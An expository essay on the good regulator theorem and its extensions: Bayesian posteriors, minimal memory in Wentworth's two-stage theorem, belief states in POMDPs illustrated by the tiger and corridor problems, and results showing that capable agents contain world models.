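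*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that results of this type are close to trivial. An agent can choose the best policy if it can tell how much utility to expect from each one. A model of what will happen is enough for that, but the agent doesn't need one. Some learning programs estimate how good each situation is without learning to predict what comes next, and a brain might do the same. Wentworth agreed that the original theorem is close to trivial, and to some extent that his own version is too.

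Conant and Ashby's comparison with the heart is better supported. An experimenter who knows how often each disturbance occurs, which responses an animal has and what each response leads to can calculate the lowest entropy that any regulator could reach, then measure how far the animal's entropy exceeds it. For the cow, the experimenter would compare the actual variation in its blood temperature with the least variation that its muscles and liver could achieve, without having to settle whether its brain contains a model of the weather.

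## What must a regulator know, and remember, when it cannot see the whole system?

A driver on an icy road cannot directly observe which way the tail of the car is sliding. He feels a tug or sees the horizon swing, and either impression can be wrong. The 1970 proof is about a regulator that responds to the state S itself, but most regulators must base their response on a signal, X, that is an imperfect guide to the state. If they must respond later, they also need to remember what they learned from X.

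### One decision

Bayes' rule turns a signal into a posterior, the probability of each state given that signal:

P(s|x) = P(x|s) P(s) / P(x).

Here P(s) is the probability of state s before the signal arrives, P(x|s) is the probability that state s produces signal x, and P(x) is the overall probability of x. Suppose that skids to the left and right are equally common and that the driver's feeling is correct nine times out of ten. When he feels a slide to the left, the probability that the tail really is sliding left is

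(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

On a sloping road where four skids out of five go left, the same feeling would justify a probability of 0.97.

Now let the regulator maximize expected utility, which is easier to analyse than entropy. Write V(r, s) for the average utility of making response r in state s. After signal x, the expected utility of r is

EU(r|x) = Σ P(s|x) V(r, s),

where the sum runs over all the states. The signal x enters this formula only through the posterior. If two signals have the same posterior, every response has the same expected utility after either of them, so a response that is best after one is also best after the other.

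Suppose the driver goes by feel on some nights and by sight on others, and each sense is correct nine times out of ten. "Felt left" and "saw left" are different signals, but both give a probability of 0.9 that the tail is sliding left. If straightening the car is worth 1 and spinning it is worth 0, then after either signal steering left has an expected utility of 0.9 and steering right has 0.1, so the driver can forget which sense he used.

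*Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* uses this argument to show that an optimal regulator can compute the posterior, discard the signal and choose its response from the posterior alone. It doesn't have to do so, because when two responses are equally good, it could make one after "felt left" and the other after "saw left" without losing anything. Wentworth regards such variation as unnecessary complexity, in the same sense that Conant and Ashby called needless randomness complex.

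The argument requires the outcome to depend on the signal only through S and the response. If the driver relies on sight only by daylight, and the road is less slippery by day, then "saw left" is also evidence about the tyres' grip. S must then include the grip, and the two signals no longer have the same posterior. When the signal identifies the state with certainty, the posterior gives that state a probability of 1, and the response becomes a function of S, as in the 1970 theorem.

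### Minimizing entropy with a noisy signal

Wentworth was not sure that the same result held for a regulator that minimizes outcome entropy. A regulator can maximize expected utility one signal at a time, but entropy depends on all the outcomes together. The driver who goes by feel has four deterministic policies:

| Response to "felt left" | Response to "felt right" | Probability that the car straightens | H(Z) in bits |
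|---|---|---|---|
| Steer left | Steer right | 0.9 | 0.469 |
| Steer right | Steer left | 0.1 | 0.469 |
| Steer left | Steer left | 0.5 | 1 |
| Steer right | Steer right | 0.5 | 1 |

A driver who wants to straighten the car should steer left after "felt left", whatever he does after "felt right". Under the entropy criterion, his best response to "felt left" depends on his response to "felt right". If he steers right after "felt right", he should steer left after "felt left". If he steers left after "felt right", he should steer right after "felt left", because this makes the car spin as reliably as possible. This dependence between responses reminded Wentworth of the problem of embedded agency, which concerns agents that are part of the world they reason about.

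Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* answers this question for a regulator that observes X and minimizes H(Z), the entropy of the outcome. The outcome can be partly random even when the system's state S and the regulator's response are fixed, so S no longer has to include details such as gravel that sometimes makes a car slide when the driver steers correctly.

His proof uses the same concavity argument that works for a regulator with a full view of the system, but applies it to one signal at a time and keeps the responses to all other signals fixed. An optimal regulator randomizes only between responses that leave the overall outcome distribution unchanged, so it can stop randomizing without raising the outcome entropy. For example, suppose the driver always steers right after "felt right" and steers left with probability q after "felt left". The car straightens with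 probability 0.5 + 0.4q. The outcome entropy is 1 bit at q = 0 and 0.469 bits at q = 1. At q = ½ it is 0.881 bits, which is above the 0.734-bit average of those two values.

The result can also be seen geometrically. The driver's possible policies form a square, with the probability of steering left after "felt left" along one side and the probability of steering right after "felt right" along the other. The four deterministic policies are its corners. The outcome probabilities change linearly across the square, and entropy is a concave function of them, so it reaches its minimum at a corner. With more signals and responses the shape has more dimensions, but its corners are still the deterministic policies. Harwood's proof amounts to moving to a corner by changing the response to one signal at a time, without increasing the entropy. The interaction between signals affects which corner is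 best, but it cannot make any other point better than the best corner.

The last step is to show that the regulator's response need depend only on the posterior, not on which signal produced it. Harwood only sketches this step, but the argument is easy to complete. Suppose that two signals have the same posterior and the regulator makes response a after one and b after the other. Since both signals carry the same information about S, the outcome distribution is the same as if there were a single signal and the regulator chose between a and b at random. The argument about randomness then applies. If the two responses lead to different outcome distributions, the regulator isn't optimal, and if they don't, it can use the same response for both signals without changing the outcome distribution. For example, a driver who goes by feel and by sight equally often, and who steers the right way by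 feel and the wrong way by sight, straightens the car half the time. His outcome entropy is 1 bit, but steering the same way after both kinds of signal would reduce it to 0.469.

The entropy result is still weaker than the one for expected utility. A rule that picks the response with the highest expected utility for each posterior remains correct when the signals' frequencies change, but an entropy-minimizing rule may have to change with them, because the usual outcome may change. Even for a regulator that saw the whole system, the best response in one state changed when two other states exchanged probabilities.

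Like the 1970 theorem, these results do not specify the regulator's internal structure. Harwood points out that the posterior in his proof is just a conditional probability, and that the regulator need not hold or update a belief. The driver can steer correctly without ever thinking of the number 0.9, as long as he knows which direction is more likely.

### Remembering before the decision is known

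The driver can manage with less than the posterior because he knows in advance what he will use the signal for. Wentworth's main theorem is about a regulator that doesn't know this. It first sees X and stores something about it in a memory, M. Later it learns Y, which determines the decision it faces, and it chooses a response R using only M and Y. Wentworth describes Y as choosing which game the regulator will play. He states four conditions under which the regulator must use a model:

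1. The regulator makes optimal decisions, in the sense of maximizing expected utility.
2. Information arrives in at least two parts, X and then Y, and the regulator has to keep what it needs from X until it decides.
3. Storing information is costly, so M contains as little as optimal decisions allow.
4. The possible decisions are varied enough. For any two signals with different posteriors, there is at least one value of Y for which the best responses differ.

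His conclusion is that the memory is the same after two signals exactly when their posteriors are the same:

M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(S|x) = P(S|x′).

Wentworth makes two further assumptions. The first is that Y has fixed probabilities that don't depend on X or S, so learning which decision has come up gives no evidence about the state. The second is that there is only one optimal strategy, where a strategy is a list of the regulator's responses to each possible Y. The proof then takes four steps.

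First, two signals with the same posterior have the same optimal strategy, because for each Y the regulator faces the same problem under both, as with a single decision, and each problem has only one solution.

Second, two signals with different posteriors have different optimal strategies. This is condition 4.

Third, the regulator's response depends only on M and Y, so if M were the same after two signals, the regulator would follow the same strategy after both. An optimal regulator therefore cannot have the same memory after signals with different posteriors.

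Finally, the regulator gains nothing by distinguishing signals with the same posterior, and the distinction takes up memory. Since M determines the posterior, the entropy of the memory is

H(M) = H(posterior) + H(M|posterior),

where the first term is the uncertainty about which posterior the signal will produce, and the second is whatever else the memory records. Condition 3 requires the second term to be zero, so M records which posterior the signal produced and nothing else.

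Without condition 3, the regulator could store the whole of X. A driver who writes down every tug he feels and every swing of the horizon has kept everything he needs, but his record of impressions is not a model of the car. Without condition 4, the regulator could store less than the posterior.

*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* calls this kind of result an obvious corollary of Wentworth's earlier minimal map theorem. According to that theorem, the posterior is the smallest summary of X that keeps everything X reveals about S. The two-stage theorem adds a reason why a regulator would have to keep all of that information.

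### A barometer and two lotteries

Suppose someone reads a barometer in the evening. Let S be 1 if it rains the next day and 0 if it doesn't. A high reading means a 0.2 probability of rain, a middling one 0.5 and a low one 0.8. In the morning the barometer is out of reach, and the person can choose between two tickets for the same prize. One wins if it rains, and the other is a lottery ticket that wins with a known probability L.

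The rain ticket is better when the probability of rain is above L, and the lottery ticket is better when it is below. If L is always 0.65, only a low reading justifies the rain ticket. The person needs to remember only whether the reading was low, so M needs two values. If L may be either 0.35 or 0.65, and the person learns which only in the morning, the best choices are as follows:

| Barometer | Probability of rain | Best ticket if L = 0.35 | Best ticket if L = 0.65 |
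|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.2 | Lottery | Lottery |
| Middling | 0.5 | Rain | Lottery |
| Low | 0.8 | Rain | Rain |

Each reading has its own strategy, so M needs three values. If the three readings are equally common, the memory contains 0.918 bits when L is always 0.65 and 1.585 bits when both lotteries are possible.

A memory with two values would have to treat two of the readings alike. Suppose the two lotteries are also equally common. With three values, the person wins the prize with probability 0.625. Merging the middling reading with either of the others lowers this to 0.6, and merging the high and low readings lowers it to 0.575. The theorem does not cover a regulator that accepts these small losses.

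The example also shows why Wentworth assumed a single optimal strategy. If L is always 0.5, both tickets are equally good after a middling reading. The person can then store that reading under the same label as either the high one or the low one, so there is more than one smallest memory. Wentworth says that his conclusion holds without the assumption, though the proof is longer. For this to be true, condition 4 has to mean that, for some decision, the two signals have no best response in common. It isn't enough for a response to be best after one signal but not the other. With L = 0.5, the lottery ticket is a best choice after a middling reading but not after a low one, yet the rain ticket is a best choice after both.

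### How varied do the decisions have to be?

In the barometer example, two well-chosen lotteries were enough to separate the three readings. If a fourth reading gave a 0.55 probability of rain, neither lottery would distinguish it from the middling reading, since 0.5 and 0.55 both lie between 0.35 and 0.65, and the optimal memory would merge the two. A third lottery with L = 0.52 would force the person to store them separately. In general, k − 1 decisions are enough to tell k different posteriors apart, provided that each new decision separates at least two posteriors that the earlier ones left together.

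If L could be any number between 0 and 1, some lottery would separate any two probabilities of rain, however close. Economists use this to find out what people believe. As *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019) explains, they take someone's probability for an event to be the value of L that makes that person indifferent between a lottery and a bet on the event, called the matching probability.

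A suitable decision always exists, even with many states. *Natural abstraction convergent preferences over information*, a 2023 forum post, gives another proof of the two-stage theorem in which the regulator has to do well under every possible utility function. If the memory has fewer values than there are posteriors, it must give two signals with different posteriors the same value. The proof then constructs a choice between two responses where the regulator needs to tell those signals apart. It writes the two posteriors as lists of probabilities, f₁ and f₂, and divides each list by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares). The first resulting list gives the pay-offs of response 1 in each state, and the second gives those of response 2. Response 1 is then better under f₁ and response 2 is better under f₂.

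For the low and middling readings, the lists are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5), with rain first. Response 1 yields 0.970 if it rains and 0.243 if it doesn't, while response 2 yields 0.707 either way. After a low reading, response 1 averages 0.825, so it is the better choice. After a middling reading it averages only 0.606, so response 2 is better. The choice is much like one between a rain ticket and a lottery with L = 0.64.

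Condition 4 holds automatically if the regulator must be ready for any utility function. But real regulators face a limited range of decisions. A thermostat that can only turn the heating on or off, and follows one rule for doing so, needs to remember at most one bit about an earlier reading.

On the other hand, the decisions don't have to be numerous if the responses are finely graded. Suppose that the person with the barometer has to announce a probability of rain, r, and pays a penalty of (S − r)². If the probability of rain is p, the expected penalty is

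p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The best announcement is r = p, so each posterior requires its own response. A single decision, known in advance, is enough to satisfy condition 4.

With more than two states, however, even a finely graded response may not require the memory to distinguish every posterior. Suppose the person has to announce the number of millimetres of rain, and the penalty is again the square of the error. The best announcement is the average of the posterior. One reading might mean exactly 10 millimetres, and another might mean either none or 20, with equal probability. Both call for an announcement of 10, so the optimal memory merges them. If the person might also have to decide whether to put out sandbags, which are worthwhile only if more than 15 millimetres falls, the two readings would require different responses and the memory would have to keep them apart.

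This condition is stronger than requiring every aspect of the state to matter to the outcome, which is how one reader summarized it before Wentworth corrected the mistake. A difference between posteriors is worth storing only if it could change the best response. A farmer's income may depend heavily on next month's rain, but if the rain doesn't affect any decision he has left to make, an optimal memory need not contain a forecast of it.

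Another reader wanted to apply the theorem to artificial neural networks. The training data would be X, the network's weights after training would be M, and a new input would be Y. He conceded that condition 4 might not strictly hold in practice, because the training examples might not be diverse enough for every difference between posteriors to change the best answer. But he expected a network to store whatever had mattered to its performance so far. Wentworth thought this was basically correct but said that anyone applying the theorem to a particular network would need to decide carefully which parts of it correspond to the variables. Condition 3 is also a problem, because a network with spare capacity can keep details of its training data that are not needed for any posterior.

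The conditions fit scientific publishing better. A researcher who reports a result doesn't know what decisions readers will use it for, and readers will see only the report. In *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty via Approximate Posteriors*, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) treat this as reporting a posterior to an audience of Bayesian decision makers. They also derive limits on how much these readers can lose if they treat a reported approximate posterior as exact.

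### When the memory is too small

A regulator whose memory has fewer values than there are posteriors has to give up some distinctions, and which ones it should give up depends on the decisions it will face. The person with the barometer should store the middling reading together with the low one if L is always 0.35, and together with the high one if L is always 0.65. Both memories have two values and, if the readings are equally common, contain the same 0.918 bits, but neither is better for every purpose.

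The statistician David Blackwell found the general rule for such comparisons. One source of information is at least as good as another for every decision if and only if one can produce the second from the first by merging or scrambling its signals, without looking at the original state. A source with more bits of information is not always better, because the bits may be about the wrong thing. *Natural abstraction convergent preferences over information* extends Blackwell's theorem to a regulator that cares about S but observes only X. It shows that a memory that distinguishes all the posteriors is at least as good as any other for every utility function, but that no smaller memory is the best of its size for all of them. There is therefore no single answer to what a regulator should remember once its memory is too small to distinguish all the posteriors, which matters for agents with finitely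 many internal states.

### Labels and probabilities

M has to record which posterior the regulator's observation produced, but it need not contain the probabilities themselves. The person with the barometer could record the posterior by writing "A", "B" or "C" on a slip of paper, and someone who found the slip would not learn that "B" stands for 0.5. Wentworth's summary of his theorem, that M has to store exactly the posterior but can use any encoding, therefore makes the memory sound richer than it needs to be.

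*Natural abstraction convergent preferences over information* makes this objection in general terms. Systems with different posteriors can have the same optimal memory, as long as the same signals are grouped together. In a second town, the three readings could mean probabilities of rain of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, and the slips of paper would still be the same as in the first town. So M alone cannot contain all the information in the posterior.

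According to the post, the agent as a whole still has to model the posterior if it can choose optimally under any utility function. The rule for using the memory supplies what the label leaves out. That rule doesn't depend on the evening's reading, so someone could work it out in advance and build it into the agent.

This defence relies on the full range of utility functions. When L can only be 0.35 or 0.65, the best choices are the same in both towns, so a person could move from one to the other and keep using the same notes and rule without making a worse choice. Wentworth's four conditions hold in both towns, yet nobody could tell from the notes and the rule whether "B" means 0.5 or 0.4. If there were a third lottery with L = 0.45, the better choice after a middling reading would be the rain ticket in the first town and the lottery ticket in the second.

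## How do belief states extend the theorem to repeated decisions?

A regulator that makes one decision can use its observation and then discard it. Most regulators must act repeatedly, and each action can change both the system and what the regulator observes next. Conant and Ashby's proof excludes such effects on the system because it assumes that the regulator does not affect the probabilities of the system's events.

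The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) compares a POMDP to a frog that jumps between lily pads in fog and cannot be certain which pad it is on.

The central result is older than the good regulator theorem. Monahan credits Striebel (1965) with proving that, for a wide class of control problems, a controller needs to keep only the probabilities of the hidden states. *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) formulated problems of this kind with a limited number of steps. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) described the shape of the solution. *Planning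 and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explained this work to researchers in artificial intelligence, using the example of a robot lost in an office building.

### The parts of a POMDP

Kaelbling and colleagues define a POMDP by six parts and illustrate it with the tiger problem. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a treasure behind the other. The agent can open a door, or listen first for the tiger.

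| Part | What it contains | In the tiger problem |
|---|---|---|
| S, states | The situations the world can be in | Tiger on the left, tiger on the right |
| A, actions | What the agent can do | Listen, open the left door, open the right door |
| T(s, a, s′), transitions | The probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ | Listening leaves the tiger where it is. After the agent opens either door, the game resets and the tiger is equally likely to be behind each |
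| R(s, a), rewards | The average immediate reward for action a in state s | −1 for listening, +10 for the treasure, −100 for the tiger |
| Ω, observations | The signals the agent can receive | A sound from the left, a sound from the right |
| O(s′, a, o), observation probabilities | The probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′ | After listening, the sound comes from the tiger's side with probability 0.85. After opening a door, either sound is equally likely and means nothing |

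The agent knows all six parts and is uncertain only about the current state. It tries to maximize the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It has the same effect as a probability of 1 − γ that the game will end after each step.

### Updating the belief

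The agent's belief state, b, is the posterior over the current state, given everything the agent has done and observed. It assigns a probability b(s) to each state s. When the agent takes action a and observes o, the new belief b′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b),

where the sum runs over all the states s. The formula works in two stages. The sum is the probability that the system is now in s′, before the agent takes the new observation into account. It adds up every way of getting there, each weighted by how likely the agent thought the starting state was. The factor O(s′, a, o) then favours the states that would make the observation likely. Dividing by Pr(o | a, b), the overall probability of observing o, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

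In the tiger problem, listening doesn't move the tiger, so the sum is just the old belief. Suppose that both sides are equally likely at first and the agent hears a sound from the left. The probability that the tiger is on the left becomes

(0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

If the second sound also comes from the left, the probability rises to

(0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.970.

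If the second sound comes from the right, the two cancel out and the probability returns to 0.5.

Another of Kaelbling and colleagues' examples illustrates the first stage. A robot is in a corridor of four squares, numbered from west to east, and its goal is square 3. It recognizes the goal when it gets there, but the other squares look the same. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction with probability 0.1. If the robot runs into an end wall, it stays where it is. At first it is equally likely to be in square 1, 2 or 4. It tries to move east.

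| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 (goal) | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After moving east, before looking | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| After seeing that it isn't at the goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After a second move east, still no goal | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The robot has seen only identical squares, yet it now has good reason to think it is at the east end. This depends on remembering which way it tried to go. Kim (2026) makes the general point in *Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that in some systems, a record of recent observations can't determine the belief without the actions that went with them.

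The online chapter *Introduction* includes a lemma that the belief doesn't depend on the policy the agent used to choose its actions. A robot that went east because of a coin toss should have the same belief as one that went east according to a plan, because both choices used only what the robot already knew. But if someone who could see the whole corridor had chosen the moves, the moves would be evidence about where the robot was.

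### Why the belief is enough

In the tiger problem, two agents with different histories can hold the same belief. If one hears a single sound from the left, and the other hears sounds from the left, the right and then the left again, both assign probability 0.85 to the tiger being on the left.

If both agents take the same action a, they have the same expected immediate reward, because it is the average of R(s, a) weighted by the belief. Each observation has the same probability for both, because that probability is the denominator of the update formula and depends only on b and a. If they then observe the same thing, they will also have the same new belief. The same reasoning applies to every later action, so any plan has the same expected total reward for both agents, and the same plans are best for both.

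The belief is therefore a sufficient statistic, a summary of the past that loses nothing relevant to the decision, so some optimal policy uses only the belief. For each belief, the agent can pick one of the best actions and take it whenever it has that belief, whichever history led there. As with a single decision, other optimal policies may differ where two actions tie.

The state still has to include everything that affects the future, such as the grip of the driver's tyres. If the agent isn't sure whether its hearing is 85% or 65% accurate, there are four hidden states, one for each combination of the tiger's side and the hearing accuracy.

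A commenter under *The Bayesian Agent* (2012), a forum post on the same update rule, objected that the agent can't use the formula unless it already knows how the world works. The author largely agreed, but said a designer could build this knowledge in. The designers of a Mars rover, for example, know the planet's gravity in advance but not the wind at the landing site, which can be treated as part of the hidden state. This shifts the problem to the designers, who still have to supply the initial probabilities and the rules by which the wind changes.

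### Choosing an action for each belief

An agent with a long future ahead can't simply take the action with the highest immediate reward. In the tiger problem, if p is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right door has an expected immediate reward of

10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100.

| Sounds heard | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected immediate reward for opening the right door |
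|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −45 |
| Left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Left, left | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| Left, right | 0.5 | −45 |

Listening always gives a reward of −1. An agent with only one action left should therefore open a door only if its probability of being right is above 0.9, since at 0.9 the expected reward for opening is also 110 × 0.9 − 100 = −1. With no information it should listen, although it will never use what it hears.

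When more actions are left, listening has a benefit that this table leaves out, because it leads to better beliefs. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, takes this into account. Write V(b) for the highest expected total reward, with discounting, that the agent can get from belief b onwards. Then

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′) ].

The first sum runs over the states and gives the expected immediate reward. The second runs over the observations and multiplies the probability of each one by the value of the belief b′ that the agent will have after it. The agent takes the action that maximizes the whole expression.

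Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the belief in the first sum comes from a correct model of the world, so it gives the true chances of being in each state. The agent therefore isn't rewarded merely for believing that it is in a good state, as the sum may seem to suggest. If the model is wrong, the belief may be wrong too, and the equation could lead the agent to pursue rewards that aren't there.

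To see the equation at work, suppose that the agent has only a few actions left and set γ to 1. With two actions left and a probability of 0.85, it can open the better door now, for an expected −6.5, and then listen once, for a total of −7.5. Or it can listen first. The next sound agrees with the earlier one with probability

0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745,

and then it can open a door for an expected 6.68. If the sound disagrees, the best it can do is listen again. Listening first is therefore worth

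−1 + 0.745 × 6.68 + 0.255 × (−1) = 3.72.

An agent with three actions and no information should start by listening, since the first sound will raise its probability for one side to 0.85. Its expected total is −1 for listening plus 3.72 for the remaining two actions, or 2.72. With one action its expected total would be −1, and with two it would be −2.

The number of remaining actions matters even at a probability of 0.970. With one action left, the agent should open a door. With two left, opening a door immediately is worth 6.68 − 1 = 5.68, because the game resets and the agent then knows nothing. Listening once more before deciding is worth 6.62. So when the game has a fixed end, the agent needs both its belief and the number of remaining actions to choose what to do. With an unlimited future and a discount factor, the expected time remaining is always the same, so the agent can choose from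 its belief alone.

Smallwood and Sondik found that V is made of straight pieces when a limited number of steps remain. With one action left in the tiger problem, V is the highest of three straight lines at each belief p: 110p − 100 for opening the right door, 10 − 110p for opening the left, and −1 for listening. With more actions left, each line represents a whole plan, such as "listen, and open the right door if the sound comes from the left, otherwise listen again". The plan has one expected total if the tiger is on the left and another if it is on the right. Its value at belief p is the average of the two, weighted by p, so it forms a straight line. V is still the highest of the lines at each point, and it is lowest somewhere in the middle, where the agent is least certain.

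### Infinitely many beliefs

The tiger is in one of two places, but the probability the agent assigns to either place can be any number from 0 to 1. With n hidden states, the agent's belief consists of n probabilities that add up to 1, so n − 1 numbers specify it. Yu and Bertsekas (2006), in *On the Approximate Solution of POMDP and the Near-Optimality of Finite-State Controllers*, say that POMDPs are hard because this space of beliefs is infinite.

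An agent that starts from 0.5 and keeps listening won't meet every number in that range. If d is the number of sounds from the left minus the number from the right, its probability that the tiger is on the left is

p = 1 / (1 + (3/17)ᵈ),

because each sound from the left multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or 17/3. A lead of three sounds gives 0.9945 and a lead of four gives 0.9990. However many agreeing sounds it hears, the agent never reaches 1, so there is always another belief further along. If it starts from 0.6 instead, it passes through a different series, with 0.895 after one sound from the left and 0.980 after two. Since the agent might start from any number between 0 and 1, a policy for every possible start has to cover the whole range.

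The belief is harder to track if the hidden state changes by itself. Suppose the tiger switches doors with probability 0.1 each time the agent listens, just before the sound. An agent that starts from 0.5 and hears left and then right now assigns a probability of 0.385 to the tiger being on the left, because the more recent sound is more informative. If it hears right and then left, the probability is 0.615. The difference between the number of left and right sounds no longer determines the belief, and the number of possible histories doubles with each further sound.

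### From a function of the state to a function of the belief

In the 1970 theorem, at least one optimal regulator chooses its response as a function of the system's state. Likewise, in a POMDP with an unlimited future, at least one optimal agent chooses its action as a function of its belief. The results have the same form because one can treat the belief as the state of a second system, which the agent observes completely.

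The new result also covers an agent whose actions change what happens later, as a thermostat's do. But its conclusion that randomness is unnecessary depends on the agent's memory. Suppose that the robot's moves in the corridor always succeed, and that it chooses each move only from what it currently sees. The three ordinary squares look alike, so a deterministic policy makes the same move in all of them. If the robot always goes east, it never reaches the goal from square 4, and if it always goes west, it never reaches it from squares 1 and 2. If it tosses a coin to choose each move, it always reaches the goal eventually, after four moves on average.

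Harwood's concavity argument doesn't rule this out, because it is about a regulator that acts only once. The robot without memory uses the same rule at every step, so tossing a coin lets it go east on one step and west on the next, which neither fixed rule allows. With a belief state, the robot can change direction without a coin. It goes east twice, and if it still hasn't found the goal, it must be in square 4, so it goes west. This plan reaches the goal in two moves on average.

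The comparison with the 1970 theorem has three limits. First, Conant and Ashby's criterion, low outcome entropy, isn't a sum of rewards. Entropy gives a score of 0 to both the skilled driver and the one who always spins the car. Fixed rewards for the two outcomes could match those scores only if both rewards were 0, but then a driver who tosses a coin would also score 0 instead of 1 bit. The Bellman equation adds up expected rewards one belief at a time, so it doesn't apply to a regulator that minimizes H(Z).

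The second limit is that the belief can contain more than the agent needs, as the posterior did for the person with the barometer when there was only one lottery. *The Bayesian Agent* describes the belief as a minimal sufficient statistic, which is correct if the aim is to preserve everything the past reveals about the present state. But with two actions left in the tiger problem, the best plan is to listen twice for every belief between 0.39 and 0.61, so the agent doesn't need to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6.

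*Introduction* treats the belief as one example of a broader class called information states. Such a summary has to determine the expected immediate cost of each action and the probabilities of its own next values. The complete history qualifies, and so does the belief, but some problems have more economical summaries:

- In some problems the state is a whole number, positive or negative, and the costs and movements are the same on both sides of zero. The agent then needs only the distance from zero, even if it can see the exact state.
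- Someone who maintains a machine that reveals its condition only when inspected can remember its condition after the last inspection or repair and how long ago that was. These two numbers replace a list of probabilities for every possible degree of wear.
- In a system with linear dynamics, bell-shaped noise and quadratic costs, the belief is a bell curve, but its average is all the controller has to keep. The width of the curve doesn't depend on the readings, so an engineer can work it out in advance.

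The third limit is that a proof that belief states are sufficient doesn't show that an optimal agent has beliefs. Kaelbling and colleagues solved the tiger problem with discounting and found that an agent starting from a belief of 0.5 should keep listening until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. This rule needs only five memory states. An agent could follow it with a peg on a board with five holes, starting in the middle, moving the peg one hole left or right for each sound, and opening the opposite door when the peg reaches an end. The holes correspond to the beliefs 0.970, 0.85, 0.5, 0.15 and 0.030, but like the slips of paper in the barometer example, they don't need to have the numbers written on them.

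## Does good but imperfect performance also require predictive memory?

A peg on a board with five holes is enough for the tiger problem because the agent has only one task, which its designer knows in advance. Wentworth's two-stage theorem comes closer to showing that a memory must hold posteriors, but it covers only agents that always make the best choice. Real agents make mistakes, and several results published since 2025 allow for this by giving the agent many goals and requiring only that its regret, the gap between its performance and the best possible, be low.

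Requiring low regret instead of optimal performance is still useful because there are many goals. Each thing the agent ignores makes it worse at some of them, so an agent with low regret can ignore only a limited amount.

### Reading transition probabilities off an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent could become generally capable without learning how its world works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation, because the world is its own best model.

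Their theorem is about a world that the agent observes fully. The world has finitely many states, its transition probabilities stay the same over time, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. Instead of rewards, the agent receives a goal, which can be a single goal such as "reach square 3", a sequence of such goals, or a choice between sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't randomize and that, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. A world model here is an estimate of every transition probability, with a limit on the error. The proof gives a procedure for computing these estimates from the agent's choices.

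Suppose the robot in the corridor can now see which square it is in. When it tries to go east from square 2, it reaches square 3 with probability 0.9. An experimenter offers it a choice of two goals. Both require it to keep returning to square 2 until it has tried to go east from there ten times. The first goal is to reach square 3 on at most r of the ten tries, and the second is to reach it on more than r. The two goals require different first actions, so the robot's first move shows which one it has chosen.

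| r | Probability of at most r successes | Probability of more than r | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.070 | 0.930 | More than r |
| 8 | 0.264 | 0.736 | More than r |
| 9 | 0.651 | 0.349 | At most r |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | At most r |

As r rises, an optimal robot switches from the second goal to the first at r = 9, the median number of successes. Dividing 9 by the ten tries gives an estimate of 0.9 for the probability of success. This estimate is exactly right partly by luck, because the robot would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.84 and 0.93. With 100 tries, it would switch at 90 for a probability of 0.9 and at 85 for a probability of 0.85. The values of r serve the same purpose as the lotteries in the barometer example.

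An imperfect robot may switch in the wrong place, but not far from the right one. If δ is 0.1, it can't afford a wrong choice in any row of the table. If δ is 0.5, it can still choose "more than r" at r = 9, because 0.349 is more than half of 0.651, but it can't make a mistake at r = 8. In general, if P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For P = 0.9, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.045. Raising δ to 0.5 increases this bound only to 0.06, and a hundredfold increase in depth reduces either figure tenfold. Even an agent that often fails must therefore encode accurate probabilities if the bound on its failures holds for deep enough goals. Rare events are an exception, because with δ = 0.1 and n = 101 the error for a transition of probability 0.001 can reach 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. The agent may therefore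 know almost nothing about such a transition.

The theorem also requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the state immediately after its first action, its choices put no limits on any transition probability. Such an agent may have to know which action is most likely to reach square 3, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Conant and Ashby's regulator acts only once, and Richens and colleagues do not accept its deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model.

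An agent can learn how good each situation is for one task without learning to predict what comes next. But their result implies that if an agent could rate situations well enough for all of these either-or goals, its ratings together would be enough to work out the transition probabilities.

The requirement that δ hold for every goal is strict, so Richens and colleagues tested what happens without it. They trained agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The average error of the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

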